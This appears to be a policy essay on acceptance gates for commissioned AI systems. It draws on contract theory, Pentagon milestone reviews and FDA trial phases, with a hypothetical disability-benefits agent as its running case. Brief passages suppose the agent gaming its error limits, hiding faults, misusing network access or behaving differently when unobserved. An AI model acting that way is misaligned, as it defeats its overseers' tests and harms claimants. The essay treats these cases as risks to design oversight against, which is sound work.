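| Attempts allowed | Chance that a fit agent never passes | Chance that an unfit agent passes | Expected result for the agency |
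|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | $9.7 million |
| 2 | 4% | 19% | $11.2 million |
| 3 | 0.8% | 27% | $10.1 million |
| 10 | almost 0% | 65% | $2.3 million |

On these figures, allowing a second attempt helps the agency, but allowing a third leaves it worse off than stopping at two. The best number of attempts could change with a more accurate test or different stakes.

A newer approach is to pay developers as evidence accumulates. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, measure the evidence with a score that behaves like a gambler's total money. The gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the system is unfit, at odds that give no profit on average if the claim is true. An unfit system then has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching a score of 10 and at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, no matter when the developer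 stops testing.

The buyer can use those limits to set milestone payments. It divides each payment by the score that triggers it and keeps the total of the results at or below the developer's entry cost. If that cost is $200,000, the buyer could offer $1 million of profit at a score of 10 and another $10 million at a score of 100, because each amount divided by its score is $100,000. A developer with an unfit system then cannot expect to profit, even if it chooses the best moment to stop.

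### Effort shifts to what the buyer measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. Rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. For example, teachers whose pay depends on exam results may drill the basic skills in the exam and neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. The paper shows that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus, even when the employer can measure one task well.

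The sample clause has this weakness. It limits referrals to caseworkers and wrongly ended payments, so an agent that continued everyone's payments, including those of people who no longer qualify, would meet both limits. The agency can add a limit on wrongly continued payments, but it will find it harder to write requirements for honest explanations or for how the agent behaves when it believes nobody is checking.

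The agency could weaken the incentive to train for the test by paying more for development and less for deployment, but the developer would then also have less reason to improve the agent. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. The agency could let the developer compete on accuracy and pay a separate firm a fixed fee to look for hidden faults, with no bonus if the agent passes, though that firm would have its own incentives, as any auditor does.

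Restrictions can also replace rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that employers should restrict outside activities most severely when they cannot easily measure the work they want done. By the same reasoning, an agency that cannot measure whether the agent would misuse network access can withhold that access.

### Progress reports that the buyer cannot check

During development, the buyer often has only the developer's word that the work is going well. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, cite a survey in which 86% of software practitioners had come across false reports. They found that a developer's own progress reports can still help a buyer who ties the right consequences to them.

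Their model has two stages, and each needs a breakthrough. Only the developer sees the first one, while everybody can see when the project is finished. The developer can also divert the buyer's money to its own benefit instead of working. With a single fixed deadline, a developer that has made no progress will eventually give up and do just that. The best contract in the model works as follows:

1. The buyer guarantees funding up to a "soft" deadline, say month 12, and then asks whether the developer has made the first breakthrough.
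2. If the developer says yes, it gets a short final deadline, say four more months, to finish.
3. If it says no, the project goes on probation. The buyer may cancel at any time, at random, until the developer reports the breakthrough.
4. A developer that reports a breakthrough during probation gets the same four months to finish.

A developer that falsely claims at month 12 that its first stage works has only four months to complete both stages and will probably fail. The buyer sets the risk of cancellation so that lying has no advantage. An honest developer with a working first stage prefers the four months to the risk of cancellation.

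Green and Taylor found that a small cost for filing a report improves the contract, because it discourages false claims and a developer that finishes early never has to file a report. The buyer also does better if the first stage is somewhat harder than the second. This gives the disability agency a reason to put difficult problems, such as conflicting medical records, into the prototype.

The model is less useful for safety because it assumes that the project is worth completing and that the buyer recognises success. An agent with a hidden fault can look finished. Progress reports can help the agency decide whether to keep funding development, but it still needs independent evidence before deployment.

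### Dependence and renegotiation

A gate gives the developer a reason to pass only if the developer believes the buyer will refuse a system that fails. The $5 million the agency has already spent should not affect whether it refuses, because it cannot recover the money either way. With the error rates used above, one failed test lowers the chance that the agent is fit from 0.7 to about 0.34. If the agency deployed it anyway, it would lose about $36 million on average.

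If the agency comes to depend on the agent, the developer can have less incentive to pass the gate. Suppose the agency let its caseworkers leave during development, and restoring the old service would now cost $40 million. Deploying the agent is then cheaper than rejecting it, even if it fails. A developer who foresees this can expect to renegotiate after a failure and will spend less on passing.

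Tetenov assumes that the buyer keeps to its announced rule, as do Green and Taylor. Feng, Westerfield and colleagues studied projects that suffer late setbacks. In their model, the sponsor should sometimes cancel at random after such a setback, but a sponsor that cannot commit to this in advance gives the contractor more time.

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows how dependence slows a buyer that wants to leave. According to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report citing the BBC, the department planned to remove all Anthropic products by the end of August 2026. The department missed that date because Claude, Anthropic's model, was built into several systems. A buyer whose system had failed a safety test would face the same problem.

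The disability agency can protect itself by keeping its caseworkers until the agent passes. Keeping them costs money, but it makes the agency's threat to refuse the agent believable. Funding a second developer would also help, though the agency would have to pay for another prototype.

### Small developers

A strict gate may also keep out good systems from small firms. Bates and colleagues note that when applicants dislike risk, some with good products may stay away from a contract designed to deter bad products. A failed $200,000 attempt that a large company could absorb might force a start-up to close. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) adds that the share of false approvals depends on applicants' incentives and private information. A buyer therefore cannot work out from the test alone how many bad systems it will approve.

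Subsidising the test makes it cheaper to submit unfit systems as well as fit ones. If the agency pays $150,000 of the test's $200,000 cost, the developer risks only $50,000 for a $10 million profit. Submitting an unfit system then becomes profitable on average once the test wrongly passes more than 0.5% of such systems, down from 2% without the subsidy.

Refunding the fee after a pass works better. A developer with a fit agent, which passes 80% of the time, would pay $40,000 on average instead of $200,000. A developer with an unfit agent would almost always lose the whole fee, so the limit stays close to 2%. Small firms would still need the $200,000 upfront, but the agency could let them pay only after a failure if they post security for the fee, so that they cannot fail the test and then default.

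## Milestone reviews in defence acquisition

In US weapons programs, some of the gates between development and production are required by law. GAO's yearly reports on the most expensive programs show that they often pass these gates before their technology is ready. Since 2025, the Pentagon has loosened several rules to get AI into use faster.

### From Milestone A to full-rate production

A major weapon program passes three milestones, A, B and C, and then a decision on full-rate production. Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* gives the sequence:

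| Decision | What it authorises | Work that comes before it |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone A | Prototypes, to mature the technology and reduce risk | Comparison of possible solutions |
| Milestone B | Engineering of the complete system | Prototypes and early design reviews |
| Milestone C | Low-rate initial production, meaning small first batches | Developmental tests and an early operational assessment |
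| Full-rate production | Production in quantity | Operational tests |

One official, the milestone decision authority, makes the decision at each milestone. The Department of Defense's *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020), the instruction for this path, makes that official the "sole and final decision authority", whom boards and staff may advise but not overrule. A named person therefore always judges the program, but that person works for the department that wants the system. The instruction also places decisions at the lowest authorised level, with the people who know the program best, who may also be the most committed to it.

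At Milestone A the official sets exit criteria, the results a program must achieve to complete the next phase. Setting them before the work starts makes it harder to fit them to disappointing results later. By Milestone C, according to the Defense Acquisition University, testing should show whether the design is stable and whether the system meets its requirements and has met every exit criterion for the engineering phase. The official may adapt the content and timing of reviews to the program, but may waive a statutory requirement only if the statute allows it.

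The program manager lists the planned tests in a test and evaluation master plan. Major test events have their own entrance and exit criteria. Developmental testing comes first, under controlled conditions, while engineers are still building the system. In operational testing, typical users try the system under realistic conditions. Running the disability agent on settled claims would be a developmental test. An operational test would put the agent in an ordinary benefits office for a month, with incomplete files and hurried caseworkers. The agent could do well on the settled claims and still fail in the office, for instance because caseworkers approved its decisions without reading them.

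### The operational test law

Major programs also have an independent tester, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the process works as follows:

1. The director approves the test plan in writing, including its funding, before operational testing begins.
2. The military runs the tests. The contractor's employees may not take part, except in jobs they would also do when the system is in combat. A study that relies only on computer modelling or simulation does not count.
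3. The director reports whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat.
4. The report goes to the defense secretary and, with identical content, to the defence committees in Congress. Only then may the department decide to go beyond low-rate production.

The law requires a report but not a favourable one, so the department can order thousands of a weapon that the director has found unsuitable for combat. The director supplies evidence, and someone else makes the decision. Congress restrains the department because it controls the money and has read the same report. The department can also start using a system before the full-rate decision. The director must then report "as soon as practicable", but soldiers may already depend on the system by that time.

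The law also covers only major programs. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), a program normally counts as major if the department expects to spend more than $1 billion on its development or $4.5 billion on buying it, in 2024 dollars. The AI agreements of July 2025 had ceilings of $200 million each. A commissioned AI system of that size can go into use without the director's report unless officials designate the program as major.

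### Paths with fewer gates

The department also offers faster paths. On the software path, a program plans briefly, releases a minimum version and then updates it in short cycles. In March 2025 the defense secretary made this the preferred path for the software in weapon systems.

The "middle tier" path has two parts. Rapid prototyping has five years to demonstrate a new capability in an operational environment. Rapid fielding should start production within six months and finish within five years. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Transition Program*, to move to rapid fielding a prototype must meet a high-priority need or reduce costs, complete its project successfully and work in a relevant environment. Air Force guidance adds that officials must end flawed concepts at this point "with extreme prejudice". But an Army program that overruns its five years can close and start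 again as a new one, and Navy guidance allows prototypes to stay in the field without entering rapid fielding.

By law, middle-tier programs do not count as major programs, however much they cost. Testing rules apply to them and to software programs, but those rules come mostly from the department's own policy, which it can waive.

### How well the gates hold

Programs pass early milestone reviews "with incomplete knowledge and overly optimistic assumptions", according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). GAO blames the budget process, which requires programs to secure funding years ahead, before anyone understands what they will need. Officials also fear losing unspent money to another program, so they sign large contracts early. The Navy, for example, exercised options worth over $3.4 billion to build six frigates before it had finished their basic and functional design. In November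 2025 it stopped work on four of them.

The latest figures, from July 2026, cover 104 programs with a planned cost of more than $2.4 trillion. Major programs now expect to take over 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. GAO thinks the average will rise, because several programs have postponed their tests or reviews without changing their delivery dates.

The rapid paths have not solved the problem. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered the middle tier with immature technologies, meaning those below level 7 on a nine-level readiness scale. Some were at level 3 or 4. Eleven programs started without identifying their critical technologies, and one of these, an infantry combat vehicle, took seven years to identify them. The F-15EX fighter, by contrast, entered rapid fielding with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. GAO recommended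 that the department require mature technology at the start, and the department agreed.

Some gates come too late to stop anything. The aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford is already on its second deployment, but the Navy does not expect to complete the ship's initial operational testing until February 2028, more than ten years after delivery. A late gate can still have some effect. The Navy started producing a new anti-radar missile before showing that it worked, and flight tests then exposed software faults. The program withheld some payments and refused to accept missiles until tests verified that they were safe and performed as expected.

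These cases suggest that testing often gets blamed for delays it only reveals. The missile's software would have been just as faulty without the flight tests. But GAO also criticises the traditional sequence, in which programs fix requirements years in advance. It praises companies that review a product's prospects at least every six months and hold back the largest sums until they have validated a basic version.

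### The Army's headset

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System is an augmented-reality headset that the Army wanted soldiers to use for fighting, rehearsing and training. Microsoft adapted it from a commercial product, much as AI companies now adapt their models for the Pentagon. The Army awarded Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion.

Soldiers gave negative feedback on version 1.0 in operational testing. The Army then produced version 1.1 without an operational test. It made nearly 10,000 headsets across the two versions. An Army evaluation reported that soldiers found them difficult to wear and no better than their existing equipment. Soldiers also complained of poor performance in low light and extra weight on their helmets.

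The Army intended version 1.2 to fix these faults and become the full-rate production model. GAO found that it did not fix them adequately. The program also skipped a planned operational assessment of version 1.2, and the Army decided not to produce that version.

By then the Army had reduced the program and the value of the award, and it told GAO that it would hold a new competition to design and prototype another version. In April 2025 the Army approved the transfer of Microsoft's contract to Anduril, a defence technology company. Development continues under a new name, starting with 400 of the version 1.2 headsets. The nearly 10,000 earlier headsets are going into storage. GAO puts the program's estimated cost at $1.8 billion, and no soldier has received a headset for regular use.

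The Army had evidence from users' feedback, which GAO credits the program with collecting from start to finish, and from the first operational test, which gave a clear warning. But production continued after the warning, whereas a failed threshold would have stopped it. The Army benefited from having agreed to a ceiling instead of a fixed purchase. By April 2025 it had committed about $1.4 billion, or 6% of the original maximum, and could still decline to spend the rest.

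### A smaller test office and a faster AI strategy

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year and described many of the office's functions as redundant. The director's legal duties, including reporting to Congress on each major program, did not change, but a smaller staff now has to review the plans and analyse the results.

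A broader reform, the department's Acquisition Transformation Strategy, followed in November 2025. Under it, programs are to tailor their test plans to their size and type, and readiness assessments for rapid prototypes may cover only how well the parts work together. Congress added its own changes in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which puts executives in charge of whole portfolios of programs, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight.

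In its AI strategy of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, told its buyers to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release and to make this "a primary procurement criterion". It listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. The department argues that military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

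The board cannot waive the operational test law, but that law covers few AI systems. Most of the testing required before a new model reaches military users is required only by policy, so the board can waive it.

The strategy also changes the incentives of officials and developers. Officials must report monthly on how fast they deploy AI, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their mission. The memo calls for benchmarks of a model's "objectivity", but it sets no safety threshold. A developer competing under these terms gains more from releasing an update quickly than from finding a fault that would delay it.

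### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which covers AI for the military and intelligence agencies. It has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Assurance means that AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that agencies must test it. The memorandum defines each of these terms. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what alignment researchers study.

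Several of its orders could support a gate. Agencies had 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. A planned roadmap for computing resources should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Agencies must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

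The same document tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency can grant exceptions to the second rule for up to a year, but its head must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The January strategy put no such limits on waivers of testing requirements.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, sees the memorandum as an attempt to have both speed and safeguards. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Michael Horowitz, he argues that it brings testing inside the government and makes assurance a term of the contract, but that the standard is only as good as the means to verify it. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks the memorandum continues more of the Biden administration's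 policy than the White House admits, and doubts that people will trust this administration to carry it out.

### Speed and its critics

There is a serious case for speed. If an AI model takes a year to pass its tests, newer models will have overtaken it by the time soldiers receive it, perhaps in reliability as well as ability. Until then, soldiers use older tools, which also have faults. Hegseth said in a January speech that the department now treats barriers such as testing and contracting as "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). GAO's 12-year average supports at least part of this argument, since every month of delay keeps troops on ageing equipment.

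*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) calls the removal of old barriers overdue, but says that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. Central Command had already used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven targeting system, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran.

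Kane and Chaudhry also argue that haste can be self-defeating, because if nobody has identified how a model fails, its users may trust it too much, or learn to distrust it and work around it. The strategy's priority projects were to hold their first demonstrations by July 2026, but the department missed that deadline.

Their criticism of the presidential memorandum is less exact. They say it requires agencies to deploy new models within a month, but that deadline comes from the January strategy, and the memorandum calls only for "rapid onboarding". They also object that it makes no office responsible for assurance, but it requires the defense secretary, through the head of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence to write the test methods. It does not specify who decides whether a particular model has passed.

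The George Washington University law article *Governance as a “Blocker”* objects mainly to the waivers. It argues that the January strategy turns oversight from a baseline into "a negotiable exception", while retirements, buyouts and layoffs shrink the workforce needed to judge when a waiver is safe. This is a stronger objection than a general complaint about speed. A board could reasonably waive a redundant test, but it may not know which tests are redundant if it lacks experienced testers.

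### What carries over to commissioned AI

Several features of the defence acquisition system would suit a buyer of AI. The disability agency could set exit criteria one phase ahead and send the examiner's report, unedited, to an outside body. It could also copy the rule that keeps contractors from setting the criteria for operational tests. The developer would still have to help run the agent but would have no say in how the agency scores it.

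Low-rate production also has an equivalent, which is a limit on use. Suppose the agent first handles 100 claims a day in one office, and a caseworker checks each decision before it takes effect. In 20 working days it would decide 2,000 claims. An agent that wrongly ends payments twice in 10,000 claims would make an average of 0.4 such errors in that time, so the trial would probably miss the fault. The agency could still learn whether caseworkers check the agent's decisions properly. It therefore needs both the trial and the large test on settled claims.

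The biggest difference between weapons and AI systems is how fast they change. A missile that passes its operational test stays much the same for years. Kane and Chaudhry call the traditional approach "test now, deploy forever" and consider it obsolete for generative models, which do many tasks and change constantly. Suppose the disability agent's developer updates its model every 60 days. A four-week office trial, followed by the 30 days that the sample clause gives the examiner, would take 58 days, so the agency would approve each version two days before the next one arrived. The process would be too slow to meet a 30-day deployment rule.

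Weapons law offers a partial answer, because it does not treat every approval as permanent. A related statute, published on the government's govinfo site, requires new survivability or lethality tests before certain upgrades go beyond low-rate production. The disability agency could likewise run the settled claims through every new version, which is quick, and repeat the office trial only when an update changes the agent's tools, its tasks or the way caseworkers use it. The contract would also have to let the agency keep using the approved version during testing. Otherwise the developer could withdraw it and leave the agency with either an untested agent or none.

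## Phases and approval in clinical trials

A US drug company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new drug on people, and must get the agency's approval before selling it. Congress wrote both rules into statute, whereas most of the Pentagon's testing rules for AI are policies that officials can waive. Between the application and approval, the company tests the drug on larger and larger groups, so more people are put at risk only as evidence about the drug accumulates.

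### What each step permits

The application to begin human trials contains the results of animal studies, details of how the company makes the drug and a plan for each study. According to FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, a team of specialists has 30 days to review the application. The trial may then begin unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, for instance because volunteers would face an unreasonable risk. The agency can also put a running study on hold. FDA's *IND Application Procedures Clinical Hold* explains that the company may not then recruit anyone new and must normally take existing patients off the drug.

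The federal rule *§ 312.21 Phases of an investigation* (eCFR) divides the trials into three phases by purpose and size. Phase 1 trials test how the body handles the drug and which side effects appear as the dose rises, generally in 20 to 80 people. Phase 2 trials test for signs that the drug works in patients with the disease, usually no more than several hundred. Phase 3 trials compare the drug's benefits with its risks in several hundred to several thousand people.

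Suppose a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000. A Phase 1 trial with 80 people has about an 8% chance of including at least one such case, and a Phase 3 trial with 3,000 people has about a 95% chance. A Phase 1 trial with no serious harms therefore justifies little more than a somewhat larger trial.

The company commits most of its money in Phase 3, so it can meet with the FDA beforehand to agree on what the trials should show. Under eCFR's *§ 312.47 Meetings*, the company sends its plans at least a month ahead, and the FDA records any agreement in minutes. The FDA must then presume that studies that follow the agreement are sufficient in objective and design, unless a significant scientific development requires otherwise. The disability agency could make the same kind of agreement with the developer before its office trial. The developer would know that the agency could not raise the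 standard after seeing a good result, but the agency could still respond to a newly discovered danger.

After Phase 3, the company applies to market the drug. FDA reviewers have six to ten months to decide, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to regulate AI in a similar way. If the FDA does not answer, the company may not sell the drug. The 1938 drug law, by contrast, let a drug go on sale if the FDA did not object within 60 days. The agency's sample clause resembles the modern rule because it allows deployment only after a written Pass. Once a drug is on sale, researchers can run follow-up studies (Phase 4) to look for harms too rare to show up among several thousand trial patients.

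The standard for approval has recently become easier to meet. The FDA long expected two convincing trials, although since 1997 it has had authority to accept one if other evidence supports it. In February 2026, two of the agency's leaders made a single trial the norm in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026). The supporting evidence can come from a related disease, animals or similar drugs. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) describes the draft guidance that followed in June. Al-Faruque's *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026) reports that former senior officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

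By convention, an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance, or one in 40, of looking beneficial in a single trial by luck. The chance of this happening in both of two independent trials is one in 1,600. How far supporting evidence makes up for the lack of a second trial depends on the quality of that evidence, which is harder to quantify.

### How many drugs pass

The best recent figures come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), which covers 10,954 development programs between 2014 and 2023. Each program is one drug for one disease.

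| Step | People who receive the drug | Share that pass | Programs left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 80 | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | 28.0% | 132 |
| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | 55.0% | 73 |
| Marketing application | No new trial | 91.8% | 67 |

Fewer than 7% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 reach the market, down from about 10% in a 2014 analysis. The rate varies by field, from 19.1% for blood diseases to 4.5% for respiratory ones. The overall success rate did not change between 2024 and 2025, according to a later industry report summarised in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026).

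Companies themselves decide on most of these stops, often because a drug has poor commercial prospects. They also now look for signs of effectiveness in Phase 1, where a failure costs less, instead of checking only for safety. Chancellor gives this as part of the reason that the share of drugs passing Phase 1 fell from more than 75% in 2006–08 to less than 40% in 2021–23.

The 91.8% pass rate at the final stage could mean that the regulator is lenient, or that companies withdraw weak drugs before applying, as one would expect when each attempt is expensive and unfit products seldom pass. The pass rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so a buyer should be cautious about judging an AI gate by how many systems it refuses.

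### Endpoints fixed in advance

An endpoint is the outcome researchers use to judge a drug in a trial, such as deaths within two years. The company names its primary endpoint and how it will analyse the result before it sees any data. If it chose afterwards, it would have many chances to find something favourable. With 20 unrelated outcomes, each tested at the usual 5% level, a useless drug has a 64% chance of appearing to affect at least one of them (1 − 0.95²⁰).

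*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large, publicly funded US trials on heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome publicly in advance, two of 25 did. Other things changed over the same years, including the quality of the standard treatment that new drugs were compared with, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

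For the disability agency, the primary endpoint is the number of wrongly ended payments in 120,000 settled claims, with a limit of 12. Suppose the agent makes 19 such errors, but only 11 of them in claims with complete medical files. The developer may sincerely argue that the other eight should not count because incomplete files are the agency's fault. The agent has still failed, because the contract had already set the endpoint. The argument might justify a different rule for the next test on new claims.

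Careful measurement does not help if the endpoint is wrong. *Certified Safe* describes how a company's laboratory approved a liquid medicine for strep throat in 1937 after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody tested whether it was poisonous. The medicine contained a chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people.

### Looking at the results early

Organisers of a trial that runs for years can check the results several times, and each check increases the chance that a useless drug will seem effective. Statisticians measure the difference between the treated and comparison groups in standard errors, a unit based on how much the difference would vary by chance. At the usual 5% level, a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors in either direction counts as an effect.

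If the organisers look five times, at equal intervals, and stop as soon as the difference passes 1.96, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. It would be 23% if the five looks were independent (1 − 0.95⁵), but each look includes all the earlier data.

Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published the most common correction in 1979. It demands overwhelming evidence at first and relaxes as the data accumulate. For five looks, the critical value at look *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*):

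| Look | Share of data collected | Critical value | Chance of exceeding it at that look if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

The overall false-positive rate stays at 5%. The final critical value is only slightly above 1.96, and planned enrollment rises by only about 3%.

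These values suit trials with many events. A test decided by a dozen errors needs its own calculation, but the danger is the same. Suppose the disability agent's developer asks for an early pass if the agent makes no more than six errors in the first 60,000 claims, half the limit for half the claims. An agent with twice the tolerated error rate would get that early pass about 4.6% of the time, compared with about 0.5% on the full test. Stopping early after a bad result carries no such risk, because an agent that has made 13 errors can no longer pass. The agency can end the test there and save the remaining claims for another attempt.

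### The data monitoring committee

In most large trials of treatments for serious illness, a data monitoring committee reviews the interim results. Its members are usually doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician, sometimes with an ethicist or a patient representative. They should have no significant financial or scientific stake in the outcome, although the sponsor (the company or institution behind the trial) normally appoints and pays them.

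The committee sees deaths, side effects and benefits separately for each treatment group, while the sponsor, the treating doctors and the patients do not. A sponsor that knew its drug was doing slightly worse than the comparison treatment might change which patients it recruits or how it defines success, and doctors might steer their sickest patients away from the trial. The committee can recommend that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor decides, but would find it hard to defend ignoring a warning about deaths.

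Pfizer received such a warning in December 2006. It had spent about $800 million on torcetrapib, a heart drug. The trial had some 15,000 patients, all taking a standard statin, and compared those who also took torcetrapib with those who didn't. The committee found 82 deaths among patients on torcetrapib and 51 among those on the statin alone, and recommended stopping. Pfizer ended the trial and abandoned the drug. By a rough calculation, the gap was 2.7 standard errors. A gap that size in the drug's favor would have been too small to justify stopping for benefit at either of the first two looks in the table above. Committees generally accept weaker evidence for stopping a harmful drug than for declaring a good one effective.

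The disability agency could restrict information in the same way during its office trial. The examiner would see the running count of errors, while the project manager and the developer would learn only whether the trial is continuing. This would also protect the test, since a developer that saw each error as it occurred could adjust the agent to the trial cases. The examiner would have more power than a monitoring committee, because the sample clause lets the examiner refuse a Pass as well as advise against one.

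### Accelerated approval

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve drugs for serious conditions on incomplete evidence. The company shows an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For example, it may show that a cancer drug shrinks tumours, rather than that it extends life. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial while patients are taking the drug. If that trial fails, or the company does not carry it out diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

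Surrogate measures can mislead badly. The drug torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol by about 72% and lowered "bad" cholesterol by about 25%, which would normally be expected to prevent heart attacks, but patients who took it died at a higher rate than those who did not.

The confirmatory trials have often been late. In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022), the inspector general of the US health department found 104 applications with incomplete trials. In 35 of them, at least one trial had passed its original completion date. A few were more than five years overdue.

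Conditional approval can become permanent without evidence that patients live longer or better. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs with more than five years of follow-up after accelerated approval. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%), yet the FDA converted 29 to full approval, in some cases because of an effect on another surrogate measure. Companies or the agency withdrew ten, and seven were still unresolved. Failure to confirm a benefit does not prove that a drug lacks one, and patients with no other treatment may reasonably accept the risk.

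Withdrawal can be slow even after a clear failure. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature births. In 2019, results from a large trial showed that the drug did not work, but the manufacturer contested withdrawal and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require the confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, and speeds up withdrawal.

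A buyer of AI can avoid part of this problem in the contract. Suppose the disability agency wants to deploy its agent after the test on settled claims and hold the office trial later. It could grant a pass that expires after six months unless the trial has succeeded by then. The developer would lose money if the trial were delayed, and the agency could stop using the agent without having to win an argument. The agency would need to keep its caseworkers for those six months so that it could handle claims without the agent if the pass expired.

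### The proposal for an "FDA for AI"

In May 2026, regulating AI models like drugs was briefly a possible US policy. Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said officials were considering an order under which companies would release such models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

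The technology industry and others in the White House resisted the idea, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Trump postponed the signing on May 21 because he disliked "certain aspects" of the text (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*), and the order he signed in June made government review voluntary. In July Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House AI adviser, ruled out an FDA for AI, arguing that an agency requiring "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out" would slow progress (PYMNTS, 2026, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*). Only weeks earlier, though, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw a version of Mythos and had paused a launch by OpenAI. Under a formal system, developers facing such interventions could at least have known beforehand what evidence would be enough.

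*Certified Safe* argues in detail for such a system, modeled more on aircraft certification than on drug approval. A company would need permission before training a very large model. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for deployment, and the company would plan an experiment to test each one. The paper argues that this is practical because few companies can afford to train such models and they all develop them in much the same way. It also concedes that writing a complete list of requirements and finding reliable experiments to test them are major unsolved problems.

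*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a more gradual route to a similar result. Companies would first share their own test results, then independent bodies would run tests, and eventually regulators might authorise each release. A dissatisfied regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training, much as a buyer can send a system back for repair.

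Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they argue that approval works poorly where the regulator cannot specify exactly what the product is or which harms to look for. Both are hard to specify for a general-purpose model. Its risks can also spread beyond its users, and several companies may share in building, adapting and deploying it. Carpenter and Ezell expect that better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, could make approval more workable later.

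These objections apply less to a contract for one system. The disability agency can specify the product and its job, and it already knows which harm it fears most. It also chose the developer and can hold that company responsible for its suppliers. The harder problem is what the agent might do outside its job.

### A molecule and a model

A drug's active molecule stays the same after its trials, so the evidence about it still applies years later. Evidence about an AI system can go out of date with the next update, so an approval has to cover a specific version together with its prompt and tools. Medical device regulators have begun to approve some planned changes to AI in advance.

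The second difference is how far the results generalise. A drug trial randomly assigns volunteers to the drug or a comparison treatment, which makes the comparison fair. But the volunteers are not a random sample of future patients, and trials often leave out the very old or people with several illnesses. Doctors can still generalise to some extent because human bodies work in similar ways. Nobody has a comparable basis for predicting how a general-purpose model will behave in uses not yet invented.

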